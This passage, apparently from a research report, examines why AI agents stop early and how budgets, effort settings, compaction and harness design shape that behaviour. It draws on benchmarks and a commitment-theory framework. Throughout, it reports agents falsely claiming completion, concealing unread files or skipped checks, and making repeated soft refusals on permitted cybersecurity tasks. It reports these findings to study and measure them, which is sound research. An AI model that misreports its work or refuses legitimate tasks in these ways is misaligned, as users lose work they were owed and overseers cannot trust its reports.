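At high effort, the agent took more than twice as long over each response and had 38% fewer turns. Its lower number of actions doesn't show that it was less persistent, because it spent more time on each decision. With only one run per task, chance could explain the drop in success from nine tasks to six, but neither of the other two models did better at high effort than at low.

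The delay also includes network traffic and retries. GPT-6.1 Sol responded faster on average at high effort than at medium, so a slow response doesn't always mean more thinking.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Outside benchmarks, an operator may change effort at the same time as other settings. This happened with Claude Code in March and April 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a user, counted how often the agent stopped early and reported an increase. In reply to complaints about the product's quality, Anthropic said that it had lowered the default effort level, that a bug had deleted some of the model's earlier reasoning, and that it had instructed the model to be brief.

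An agent could appear to give up because its default effort setting is lower. The model may then do less checking and finish sooner, as GPT-5.6 Sol did at low effort on SWE-Bench Pro. An agent could also appear to give up if the harness deletes earlier reasoning, because the model can lose the plan behind its actions, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol in ARC-AGI-3's official harness. An instruction to keep messages brief could have a similar effect, since a model might also apply it to the work and leave out a step.

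Because the changes overlapped, the total number of early stops isn't enough to work out how much each one contributed. Undoing them one at a time would not fully settle this either, since their effects might depend on each other. For instance, missing reasoning might hurt a model's performance more at low effort than at high effort. The mix of users' tasks can also change from week to week, and some users may have raised the effort setting themselves.

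Laurenzo's count is evidence that users encountered more early stops, but it came from ordinary use without a controlled comparison, so it cannot establish that the lower effort setting caused them or that the model had become less committed to its goals. A controlled test would run the same tasks many times with each change alone and with the changes combined, keeping the model and the rest of the harness fixed.

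## Declaring success too early

Many agents that stop early also report that they have finished, which makes the early stop easy to miss. A budget can contribute to a false report in several ways, sometimes without the agent reaching a limit.

### Four routes from a budget to a false completion

In the simplest case, the run reaches its limit, and the harness submits the model's partial work and records the truncated run as a completion. The model never reports that it has finished, and the transcript usually ends with a tool call instead of a closing message.

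When a harness requires a final answer on the last turn, a search agent may still have sources to check. If its previous response included a plan for another search, it had probably identified the evidence as incomplete. The harness's instruction to answer appears in the transcript just before the answer. If the required format has no room for doubts, a confident answer is weak evidence of the model's actual confidence.

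If compaction leaves some of the requirements out of the summary, the model may mistakenly report that the task is done. The closing message won't reveal the omission, but comparing the user's request with the summary will.

An agent may also skip a check to save tokens, and report that its work is correct when it only expects it to be. The transcript shows a last edit with no test after it, followed by a claim that the code works. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, found this pattern in four of nine final reports that the record contradicted. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. Agents also skip checks when they have plenty of tokens left, so a reader should blame the budget only if there is also a sign that the model was trying to save tokens, such as a remark about how many remained.

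### Later sessions that mistake progress for completion

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how a limited context window can indirectly lead an agent to declare success too early. Anthropic had agents build apps that were too large for one window, so the work continued over several sessions. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new instance of the agent would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done.

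The new instance probably judged the project finished because it had no memory of the earlier sessions, and a working app with several features can look complete. It may also have had most of its own context window left, so a count of its unused tokens would not show that the limited window contributed to the mistake.

Anthropic's remedy was to define "finished" in writing before coding began. According to its later summary, an initializer agent broke the product specification into a task list. A coding agent then implemented one feature at a time and left files for the next session. If the list has 40 features and 25 are done, a new instance can see that 15 remain. Working on one feature at a time also makes a session less likely to end with several half-built features.

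The list helps only if the initializer includes every requirement and later sessions mark features as done only when they work. Anthropic's account describes engineering practice rather than a controlled experiment, so it can't show how many false completions the list prevented. The company's later design uses separate planner, generator and evaluator agents, so it no longer relies only on the agent that wrote the code to judge whether the code is finished.

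### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix ten bugs in an online shop. The agent fixes the first seven, the harness compacts the conversation into a summary, and the agent then writes "All items complete" even though bugs 8 to 10 are still present. Why the agent made this mistake depends on what the summary contains.

| Contents of the summary | Likely explanation | What to check next |
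|---|---|---|
| Seven bugs fixed; no mention of the others | The model lost three requirements and believed it was done | Whether the user's original list was still in the context |
| All ten bugs fixed | The model repeated an error in the summary | What the model that wrote the summary had to work from |
| Bugs 1–7 fixed; causes of 8–10 found | The model mistook a diagnosis for a repair | Whether it edited the relevant files |
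| Bugs 1–7 fixed; 8–10 remain | Compaction did not cause the false claim | Whether the agent worked on 8–10 afterwards |
| Bugs 1–7 fixed; 8–10 remain; tokens nearly gone | The model may have hurried because it expected to run out | How many tokens were really left |

In the fourth case, the agent may have tried to fix the last three bugs and wrongly thought it had succeeded. If it made no further tool calls, its claim contradicted information in its context. It might have misread the summary, or it might have known that work remained and stopped anyway. Only the latter would be abandonment. Abandonment is unlikely in the first two cases, because the agent had been told that nothing remained or had no record of the missing work.

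### PaperBench and agents that could not stop

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) tested what happens when an agent can't end its run early. It gave agents up to 12 hours each to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and scored each attempt against a detailed list of requirements. When allowed to stop early, five of the six models frequently did, claiming either that the replication was complete or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve.

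The researchers then tested three of the models in a second harness, which had no submit tool and included instructions encouraging the model to work piece by piece.

| Model | Score when it could end early | Score when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | Not tested |
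| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The second harness changed both the stopping rule and the instructions, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that did not often finish early, and its score fell, which suggests that the new instructions suited it badly. A longer, 36-hour run raised o1's score only to 26.0%, and o1 made most of its progress in the first hour. Its gain over the first harness must therefore have come mainly from extending runs that had ended very early or from the new instructions.

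Even after the extra work, o1 was far from fully replicating the papers. Its score for writing the required code rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but its score for matching the papers' results stayed at zero.

Companies have since replaced all six models, so these scores are out of date. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests current agents on 93 papers from 12 research areas. Average scores range from 27.53% to 59.08%, and the best agent fully reproduces 13 papers. The tasks and scoring differ from PaperBench's, so the two sets of scores can't be compared to measure progress between 2025 and 2026.

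### How often current agents wrongly claim success

The best recent evidence on early stopping itself comes from *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), which tested nine models on 69 software projects. Each project is a sequence of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. Each step has a budget of two to four hours, and a timer shows the agent how much time remains. Hidden tests determine whether the step passes.

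Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. A model labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports, with these results for the failed steps:

| Final report on a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| Claims completion and names no shortcoming | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| Gives no final report | 19% |
| Cites the time budget as a reason for stopping | 3% |

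The agents that named a problem stopped with a median of 66 minutes left. They left work undone that they knew about, though they had not falsely claimed success. Claims of completion were also poor evidence that a step had passed. Steps that an agent claimed to have completed failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

Some of these claims are less misleading than they look. A step can fail because of a bug introduced in an earlier step. In the optimisation projects, 88.2% of failed steps produced correct output but were not faster than the reference solution, so an agent could accurately report that it had sped up the code and still fail.

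Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by checking what agents did instead of whether their work was correct. They asked twelve models to review collections of files that fit within each model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap.

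Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. These rates may not apply to ordinary work, because the researchers made the collections large after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Other studies count how many failed tasks agents claimed to have completed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. *RUIBench* (2026) and *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents control robots.

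| Benchmark | Failures in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|
| AppWorld, agents that signal completion | 75.8% |
| *RUIBench*, Claude Code | 82.1% |
| *RUIBench*, Codex | 70.9% |
| *CodeActionBench*, three configurations | 15%, 34% and 27% |

*CodeActionBench* may have lower rates partly because its agents have to state whether they succeeded or failed. It also counts runs without a claim separately. Of these, 69 reached a budget limit and in one the agent stopped without giving a verdict. A benchmark that treated every ending as a claim of success would have wrongly counted all 70 as such claims.

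No published study appears to isolate the effect of a budget on false completions. That would require running the same agents on the same tasks with different budgets and comparing how often they claimed success on unfinished work. Zeng, Liu and Lin ran each model only at the highest effort setting its harness supported, and concluded that they can't tell from these runs whether more time would help.

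In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade agents to delegate to subagents, which are separate instances of a model that each handle part of a task. Delegation gave agents more capacity for reading and led to more complete reviews, but when a review remained incomplete, agents still did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Many false claims of success also come too early to be easily explained by a shortage of budget. In *Done, But Not Sure*, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress on any part of the task.

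### Checks that catch a false completion

An agent's own tests are a weak safeguard. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents ran tests on 97% of requests. Submissions that followed a passing test still missed the hidden requirements 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the misses followed a passing test, these figures imply a miss rate of about 9% for the other submissions. *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests agents on software that changes in stages, found a similarly small difference. In comparisons of attempts at the same stage, 52.9% passed the hidden tests after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one.

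An agent that misreads a requirement will usually write tests with the same mistake, but tests from an independent source can expose it. In one *Multi-step SWE* project, Claude Opus 5.5 built a public conformance suite and fixed the bugs it revealed in a successful run, while Gemini 4 Argon tested only against one existing program in a failed run.

Outside tests can still miss errors in anything they don't cover. In another project, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but gave some page elements the wrong size. Two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden ones. Passing a test also doesn't show that the agent's account of its work is accurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can succeed at a task and still misdescribe what it observed or produced.

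A separate model can check work for which no tests exist. In an analysis of 23 tasks from *RUIBench*, a fresh model looked only at the final images the agent had received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents therefore often had evidence of failure but did not act on it. These figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the checker would reject finished work.

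A checker's accuracy also depends on what it is given. Advani found that models judging a whole transcript treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. A checker given only the final state can't make that mistake, but it can miss a problem that the final images don't show.

Telling the agent about its failed actions helped less, lowering the share of failures that ended in a claim of success from 87.5% to 81.2% in *RUIBench*. Automatic retries lowered the share to 75.0% but did not improve task success. These percentages could come from as few as 16 failures, in which case each change would be a single run.

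A checklist in a file protects against forgotten items, but there is no comparable measurement of its effect. *FeatureArc* offers indirect evidence that covering every item on a list does not ensure that each one works. Even when agents wrote tests aimed at every listed criterion, 45% of stages failed the hidden tests.

In the ten-bug example, outside tests for all ten bugs would catch the false claim whatever the summary contained. A checking model would need the user's original list, because it would approve the work if it saw only a summary that mentioned seven bugs. A checklist file would show the agent that bugs 8 to 10 remained, if the agent read the file and had not already ticked them off.

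## Telling abandonment from truncation in a single run

An outside check can show that a task is unfinished, but not why the agent stopped. Two agents might leave the same program half-repaired, one because it wrongly concluded that the rest was impossible, the other because it stopped pursuing a goal it still thought it could reach. Only the second abandoned its task. To tell them apart, a reader needs a definition of commitment and a way to test the run against it.

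### When a committed agent may stop

Researchers worked on this question long before language models. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop a goal, and meant the definition partly as a specification for artificial agents. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate it in a form that is easy to apply. An agent is committed to a goal if

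- it believes the goal has not been achieved yet;
- it wants the goal to be achieved at some point; and
- it goes on wanting this until it believes that the goal has been achieved, that it never will be, or that the reason for having it no longer holds.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) calls an agent fanatically committed if it drops a goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. An agent with a relativized commitment may also drop the goal when some other specified condition holds. Most tasks that people give AI agents involve relativized commitment, since the user can cancel the task or set a deadline.

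Abandonment is a stop that none of these conditions covers. If B stands for "the agent believes", *p* for the goal and *q* for the reason behind it, an agent abandons *p* when

it stops, and not B(*p*), and not B(never *p*), and not B(not *q*).

In words, the agent stops although it believes the goal neither achieved nor impossible, and nobody has released it from the task.

| Who ended the work | What the agent believed | Classification |
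|---|---|---|
| The harness | Anything | Truncation |
| The agent | The goal was achieved, wrongly | Mistaken belief |
| The agent | The goal was impossible, wrongly | Mistaken belief |
| The agent | The goal was impossible, correctly | Justified stop |
| The agent | The user had released it, correctly | Justified stop |
| The agent | None of these | Abandonment |

An agent can also stop because it wrongly expects to run out of tokens. If an agent claims success while believing the work is unfinished, the stop is abandonment and the claim is a false completion.

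A limit releases an agent from its task only if the agent knows about it. Levesque and colleagues note that people who commit to something together can use an expiry date as an escape clause, and an instruction such as "spend no more than 40 turns on this" works in much the same way. A 40-turn cap that exists only in the harness's settings cuts the run off without releasing the agent from the task.

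Under this definition, an agent can drop a goal as impossible only if it believes the goal will never be achieved, so an agent that gives itself a one-in-twenty chance and stops has abandoned the goal. Most users would not want an agent to spend $100 on a chance that small, but few say so in the instructions. Two careful readers who agree about what an agent believed can therefore disagree about whether it abandoned the task, because they disagree about what the user implicitly allowed.

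Stopping work is also different from dropping a goal. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) discusses Singh's 1992 criticism that, under the original theory, an agent could satisfy the definition of commitment without ever acting on its goal. Creel and colleagues fix this by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever. A language model that ends its turn with a question may likewise still have the goal, even if the harness treats the question as the end of the run.

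The 1990 theory also covers what an agent owes the person it works with. In an example from Levesque and colleagues, one driver leads another until the second knows the way home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the other driver lives, he has to give up on leading him there, but their definition gives him a new goal of letting the other driver know. By the same standard, an agent that correctly finds a task impossible and stops without saying so has not abandoned the task, but it has failed to tell the user.

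### Five tests on one run

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a sales report run in under ten seconds without changing its figures. The report takes 90 seconds at the start and 24 seconds when the agent's run ends at turn 40.

The first thing to check is the recorded end reason. If the log shows a turn cap of 40 and an unanswered tool call, the run was truncated, and there is no way to tell from the log how long the agent would have kept going. With a cap of 40, even an ordinary closing message at turn 40 doesn't prove that the agent chose to stop, because some harnesses ask for a final answer on the last turn. In this run, though, the cap was 60, and the model closed with a message saying that the remaining time was spent in the database and that ten seconds was out of reach. That rules out truncation and makes the ending, on its face, a declared impossibility.

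The next test is to resume the run from the same state with a larger budget and nothing else changed. This works best on a truncated run, because the harness can return the result of the pending tool call and the agent can continue. If the report drops below ten seconds at turn 52, the cap had prevented the agent from succeeding. If the agent stops by itself at turn 43, the tester has seen how it ends the run and can apply the remaining tests to that ending. If it is still working without progress at turn 80, the tester does not yet know how it would end the run.

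If the model ended the run itself, there is no pending result to return, so the tester can instead generate turn 40 again from the same history, say ten times. The responses will differ because models usually produce text with some randomness. If nine of them end the run with the same claim, the stop is a stable response to the situation, but if only two do, the original ending was partly chance.

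The next step is to send a neutral request, such as "Please continue," that doesn't hint that ten seconds is achievable, that the agent stopped too soon or that many turns remain. If the agent then stores the exchange rates instead of looking each one up, and the report takes eight seconds by turn 55, the goal was possible and the agent's claim at turn 40 was wrong. If the claim was sincere, the agent held a mistaken belief. If the agent works for another hundred turns and gets nowhere, the result supports its claim but doesn't prove it.

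The verdict would be different if the message at turn 40 had read, "Storing the exchange rates would probably bring this under ten seconds." The agent would then have named a promising step and stopped without taking it, which is about the clearest sign of abandonment a transcript can contain. It might still have been waiting for permission.

The fourth test gives a new instance of the model the user's request and the current files, but not the conversation. If it succeeds where the continued run failed, something in the conversation probably hindered that run, perhaps the conclusion about the database. If both fail, the result is harder to interpret because the files still contain the first agent's design. Running another instance from the original files would show whether any second attempt does just as well. These tests reveal little about the first agent's commitment, since each new instance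 receives the goal afresh.

Finally, you can test whether knowing about the limit affected the agent by resuming the run from turn 30 several times with the 60-turn cap stated in the instructions and several times without mentioning it. If the agent usually stops near turn 40 when it knows about the cap but continues to turn 60 when it doesn't, the expectation of running out contributed to the stop. A remark in the transcript about running out of tokens is a good reason to run this test but can't replace it, because models also make such remarks in successful runs.

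### Two thousand turns

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, ran a large version of the continuation test. They gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 41 long cybersecurity tasks. The score for each task was the number of milestones reached, out of 16. Agents could have an automatic checker verify their work at any time, and they kept credit for every milestone it confirmed.

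In the original harness, a run could last 2,000 turns but ended at the first response without a tool call. No run ended at the turn limit. DeepSeek itself ended 119 of its 123 runs (96.7%), and MiMo ended 114 of 123 (92.7%). Of the other 13 runs, nine hit the limit on the length of a single response, three ended in errors and one filled its context window.

The researchers then used a harness that prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped and compacted the conversation when it reached 850,000 tokens. DeepSeek's mean score rose from 3.07 to 4.90, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39.

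Those averages compare separate sets of runs. The progress that agents made after their first stop, within the same run, is more direct evidence:

| Continued runs | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one stop | 116 | 41 |
| Runs that gained milestones afterwards | 53 (45.7%) | 22 (53.7%) |
| Average gain after the first stop | 1.56 | 1.90 |

These gains account for about four fifths of the difference between the two harnesses. Having another try does not fully explain the advantage. When Kang and colleagues pooled the milestones DeepSeek reached in three separate runs of the original harness, the total was about 3.6 per task, compared with an average of 4.90 for a single continued run.

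DeepSeek's average gain fell from 1.57 points between turns 101 and 200 to 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, the share of its turns that were stop responses, each of which the harness answered with a request to continue, rose from 1.0% to 41.9%. After four stops within 20 responses, DeepSeek made no further progress before the next compaction in 96.1% of cases, and MiMo made none in 99.6%. The first stop therefore often came too early, but most of the later ones lost no progress.

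Agents also sometimes reached milestones they had declared impossible. DeepSeek judged a milestone impossible in at least one summary in 82.9% of its runs, and MiMo did so in 49.4%. In the cases that Kang and colleagues compared, DeepSeek later reached the milestone 10.6% of the time and MiMo 13.7%. These agents sometimes changed their minds, or at least kept working as if they had, whereas Levesque and colleagues had assumed, for simplicity, that an agent never does so once it believes a goal is unachievable.

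The percentages cover only milestones that the agent judged impossible in some runs of a task but not in others. In the runs without that judgment, agents reached the same milestones about twice as often, 21.8% of the time for DeepSeek and 28.7% for MiMo. But the comparison favors those runs, because it counts milestones reached at any point in them, and in the other runs only milestones reached after the judgment. In most cases, the agent never reached the milestone it had called impossible. It may have been right, or it may have stopped trying.

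### What a request to continue changes

A request to continue is a new instruction that gives the agent another reason to pursue the goal. An agent that had dropped the goal might resume work because the user asked, just as one that had only paused would. Progress after the request is therefore good evidence that the agent could have done more, but weak evidence about whether it was still committed to the goal when it stopped.

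The message that Kang and colleagues used was not neutral either. They told the model that it had not exhausted its budget, and that it should refine its approach and aim for the highest level still within reach. They did not say how many turns remained, but the message still corrected an agent that had stopped because it thought it was nearly out of budget or had done enough.

The continued runs also used compaction, unlike the originals. This can hardly have mattered before the first stop, since only one of the 246 original runs filled its context window. After that stop, compaction made room for a long run and cleared away old history. The size of its effect can be seen on the 21 tasks where a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached the top level. Kang and colleagues ran DeepSeek on these tasks with several ways of managing the context, using the same request to continue in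 every harness except the original.

| Harness | Mean score, out of 16 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ends at the first stop | 3.51 | $0.21 |
| Lets the model decide when to compact | 4.17 | $2.57 |
| Deletes the history, keeps code that earned credit | 5.17 | $3.24 |
| Hands subtasks to separate branches | 5.89 | $3.54 |
| Summarises at 850,000 tokens | 5.95 | $3.36 |
| Also summarises after repeated stops, and marks claims of impossibility as unproven | 6.65 | $2.82 |

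The benefit of continuing ranged from 0.66 to 3.14 points, depending on the harness, so the request can't explain all of it. Frequent compaction doesn't explain it either. When the researchers lowered the compaction threshold from 850,000 tokens to 250,000, average compactions per run rose from 3.5 to 17 and the score fell from 5.95 to 5.68. No harness combined the request with the uncompacted conversation, so the effect of the request alone is unknown.

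The harness that deleted the history is close to the fresh-context test. Deleting the history worked much better than stopping, but not as well as summarizing it, which suggests that the conversation contained more useful findings than harmful conclusions.

One reading of the higher scores is that stopping early is as much a property of the agent as its skill is. A user with an ordinary harness gets the lower score. The rest comes from a program that kept prompting the agent to continue, which is little evidence of the agent's own persistence. Kang and colleagues favour another reading, that the early stop hides what the model can do. Typing "continue" takes no skill, so a security risk assessment that ends at the first stop will underestimate what the model could achieve for a determined user.

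The first reading is better for judging whether an agent pursues its goals persistently, because that depends on whether it stops unprompted, while the second is better for judging what a model could be made to do. Neither reading justifies counting all 119 DeepSeek stops as abandonment, because stop responses include declarations of completion and claims that nothing more could be done.

### Stops that would be sensible

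Of DeepSeek's 116 continued runs that stopped at least once, 63 gained no milestones after the first stop, and the same was true of 19 of MiMo's 41. In hindsight, ending those runs at the first stop would have saved most of their cost. On the 21 tasks in the table, a run with ordinary summaries cost 16 times as much as one that ended at the first stop. The case for stopping was stronger on the other 20 tasks, where continuing raised DeepSeek's score by only 1.20 points, compared with 2.44 on the 21.

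Some failures are predictable almost from the start. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by three small models, with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations, after each of the first six rounds, whether the run would fail. They then calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended the runs the classifier flagged, with thresholds set to let about 90% of the successful runs finish.

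At best, this saved 60.2% of the generated tokens in the crafting game and 54.9% in the shop. The smallest saving across the six combinations of model and environment was 24.7%. When the target was to keep 97% of the successes, the best savings fell to 31.6% and 26.4%.

An agent that recognised such a run and said so would often be right to stop. But at the 90% setting, about ten of every hundred runs that would have succeeded are stopped early, and afterwards they look just like the failures. A prediction of failure is also weaker than a belief that the goal is impossible, because it covers only one model's chances in one attempt of at most 20 rounds. Another attempt might succeed. Because the classifier works from the first round, it may partly be detecting that the task is hard for the model, before anything has gone wrong. Whether the agent should stop then depends on whether the user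 accepts a low chance of success as a good enough reason.

When such a classifier ends a run, the run counts as truncated, so a harness that used one would need to record a separate end reason for these runs.

Ruan and colleagues also tried to predict failure from outward signs, such as the number of tokens, error messages and the probability the model assigned to its own words. These predictions were barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth. They didn't use the content of what the model wrote, so the result doesn't show how much a careful reader could learn from the text.

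### How far to trust the reasons an agent gives

The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts in which nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks. The models date from February 2024 to May 2025, so the rates are out of date, but reading a transcript still involves much the same difficulties. A run ended only when the agent found the answer, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. If a response contained no tool call, the harness prompted the model to proceed.

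No agent could quit under these rules, so any that gave up did so while the run continued. Some claimed that the task was impossible, asked for help or wrote instructions for the user to carry out. Others summarised their progress and made no more tool calls. The institute calls these responses soft refusals. They made up 20% to 60% of three models' responses on the unsolved tasks it scanned, but the newest model from each developer almost never produced them.

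Run length was a poor guide to effort. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so counting turns or tool calls would have made it look persistent.

A reader can sometimes check an agent's stated reason for stopping. One model explained at great length that it could not go on because it lacked access to essential program files. If the files were there, the agent was mistaken. If they were missing, the task was broken, the agent was right to stop, and its zero score doesn't measure its persistence or skill.

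When there are thousands of transcripts, researchers usually have another model read them. The institute's scanner classified each message separately, using a fixed set of labels and without access to the tool calls or reasoning. It could detect a message in which the agent called the task unsolvable, but not whether the agent had tried anything first. Kang and colleagues had two people review 50 of their model's labels, and the reviewers judged 92% of them correct. That figure measures how accurately the model identified whether a summary called a milestone impossible. It doesn't show whether the statement reflected a belief the agent would act on, or whether it was why the agent stopped.

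Levesque and colleagues' theory of commitment assumes that agents have perfect introspection about their own beliefs and goals, so it doesn't address whether an agent's stated reason for stopping is the real one. A language model might decide to stop and then compose a plausible explanation. A researcher can test this by changing the stated reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Kang and colleagues found that after a summary that called some milestone impossible, DeepSeek worked for an average of 66 turns before stopping again, compared with 116 after other summaries. The judgment might have caused the earlier stop, or a stalled run might have produced both. So the researchers had the model record such judgments as unproven. With otherwise ordinary summaries, the mean score was 5.32 with this change and 5.95 without it. When the harness also compacted after repeated stops, the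 mean was 6.65 with the change and 6.14 without it. Scores varied far more than this from task to task, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the stated judgments were hurting the agents' performance.

A stated reason deserves more trust when it is specific and fits what the agent did beforehand. In the sales report example, the agent blamed the database. That claim is a guess unless the agent had timed the database, for example at turn 38, and found that it took 20 of the 24 seconds. The claim would then rest on a measurement, even if the agent was wrong to conclude that nothing could be done. Some agents stop without giving any reason, or leave only a record that they quit, as in ScrambleToolBench's counts. Unless further tests reveal more, the most accurate label for such a run is "stopped by choice, reason unknown".

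## Why studies with different budgets cannot be compared directly

Suppose an agent that is still running at the start of any ten-turn block has a 10% chance of quitting during the block, a 20% chance of succeeding and a 70% chance of still working at the end. Two research teams test this agent on the same tasks, one with a cap of 20 turns and the other with a cap of 100.

Of 1,000 runs, 100 quit and 200 succeed in the first block, which leaves 700. In the second block, 70 quit and 140 succeed. The 20-turn cap then cuts off the other 490, while the team with the longer cap lets them continue.

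| Turn cap | Quit | Succeeded | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| 50 | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| 100 | 32% | 65% | 3% |

When the limit rises from 20 to 100 turns, the share of runs that fail for any reason falls from 66% to 35%, but the share that quit nearly doubles. Quits account for about a quarter of the failures at 20 turns and 92% at 100. A team using the 20-turn limit would therefore report that the agent fails mostly by running out of turns, while a team testing the same agent with 100 turns would report that it fails mostly by giving up.

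Comparing agents under different caps can even reverse their ranking. Suppose a second agent has a 6% chance of quitting and a 12% chance of succeeding in each block. It is less likely to quit than the original agent in every block, but it quits in 29% of runs when the cap is 100 turns. Someone who compared this figure with the original agent's 17% at 20 turns would wrongly conclude that the second agent gives up more easily.

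### Runs that never reached their own ending

Statisticians call an observation censored if it stopped before the event of interest happened. In a medical trial, a patient who is still alive on the last day is censored, because the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. An agent's run that hits a 20-turn cap is also censored, because the agent had neither quit nor succeeded by then, and nobody knows what it would have done with more turns.

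Counting runs cut off by the turn limit as quits would wrongly raise the quit rate in the 20-turn study to 66%. It would also be wrong to treat them all as persistent, because a third would eventually have quit.

If the team drops the censored runs in this example, quits make up 33% of the remaining runs under either cap. The two figures match only because quitting is always half as likely as succeeding. An agent might instead tend to succeed early and quit late, with a 2% chance of quitting and a 28% chance of succeeding in each of the first two blocks, then 20% and 10% in each later block. With the censored runs dropped, quits would then make up 7% of the rest at 20 turns and 35% at 100.

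Real agents are unlikely to have constant chances. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes a family of computer-use models, compared run length with success rate. Very short runs tended to fail because the agent answered too soon. Success peaked at a small number of steps, then declined steadily as runs grew longer. The runs that a cap removes are therefore not a random sample, and leaving them out would probably make these agents look more successful than they are.

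### Endings that rule each other out

An agent that succeeds can no longer quit, so success and quitting are competing outcomes. Standard methods for censored data give misleading results if the researcher treats a success as a run that was cut off.

In the example, an agent that has not succeeded has a 90% chance of getting through each block without quitting. If successes are treated as censored, the estimated quit rate after ten blocks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, but the true figure is 32%. The same method applied to successes gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the two endings together would account for 154% of the runs. The 65% would be correct only for a hypothetical agent that could never succeed and kept quitting at the same rate.

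A measure called the cumulative incidence avoids the error. For each block, the researcher multiplies the share of runs still going at the start by the chance of quitting in that block, then adds up the results:

quit rate after *n* blocks = *S*₀*q*₁ + *S*₁*q*₂ + … + *S*ₙ₋₁*q*ₙ

*S* is the share of runs that have neither quit nor succeeded, and *q* is the chance that such a run quits in the next block. For the example, the formula gives 0.10 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹), or 32%.

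The cumulative incidence can also be used to compare studies with different turn caps. The team with the 100-turn cap can calculate its quit rate at turn 20 and will get 17%, the same as the other team. This requires knowing the turn at which each run ended and why, which a table of final percentages does not show. The team with the 20-turn cap cannot calculate its quit rate at turn 100, because it has no data after turn 20.

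This comparison assumes that the agents behave the same way under both caps. An agent told it has only 20 turns may hurry, so its run may differ from the first 20 turns of a longer one. A harness that prompts the agent for a final answer on the last turn also changes how the run ends.

### Caps that cut some runs sooner than others

A turn cap stops every unfinished run at the same turn. A token budget or time limit stops wordy or slow runs after fewer turns than other runs, which can distort estimates of how often agents quit per turn.

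Suppose half the runs are brief and half are wordy. In every ten turns, a brief run that is still going has a 5% chance of quitting and a wordy one has a 15% chance, while both have a 20% chance of succeeding. A token budget ends the wordy runs at turn 20 but lets the brief ones continue to turn 100, so after turn 20 researchers can observe quits only among the brief runs. If they assume the wordy runs would have quit at the same rate as the brief ones after that point, they will estimate that 26% of all runs quit by turn 100. Without the token budget, 31% would have quit by then.

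The bias would go the other way if wordy runs were less likely to quit, which might happen if the extra words came from careful checking. One remedy is to measure quitting on the same scale as the cap. For example, a token budget cuts off every run at the same number of tokens, so a quit rate per million tokens avoids this problem. Another remedy is to report brief and wordy runs separately for as long as both kinds are still running.

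### What larger budgets did to benchmark scores

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much a score depends on the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It also used earlier data from two sets of cybersecurity tasks, which brought the total to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

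The researchers gave the models far more tokens than usual, with caps of 5 to 30 million per run on the five main benchmarks and up to 100 million on the cybersecurity tasks. These caps counted input, output and reasoning tokens. The harness compacted the conversation when it passed 130,000 tokens. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half of those runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement.

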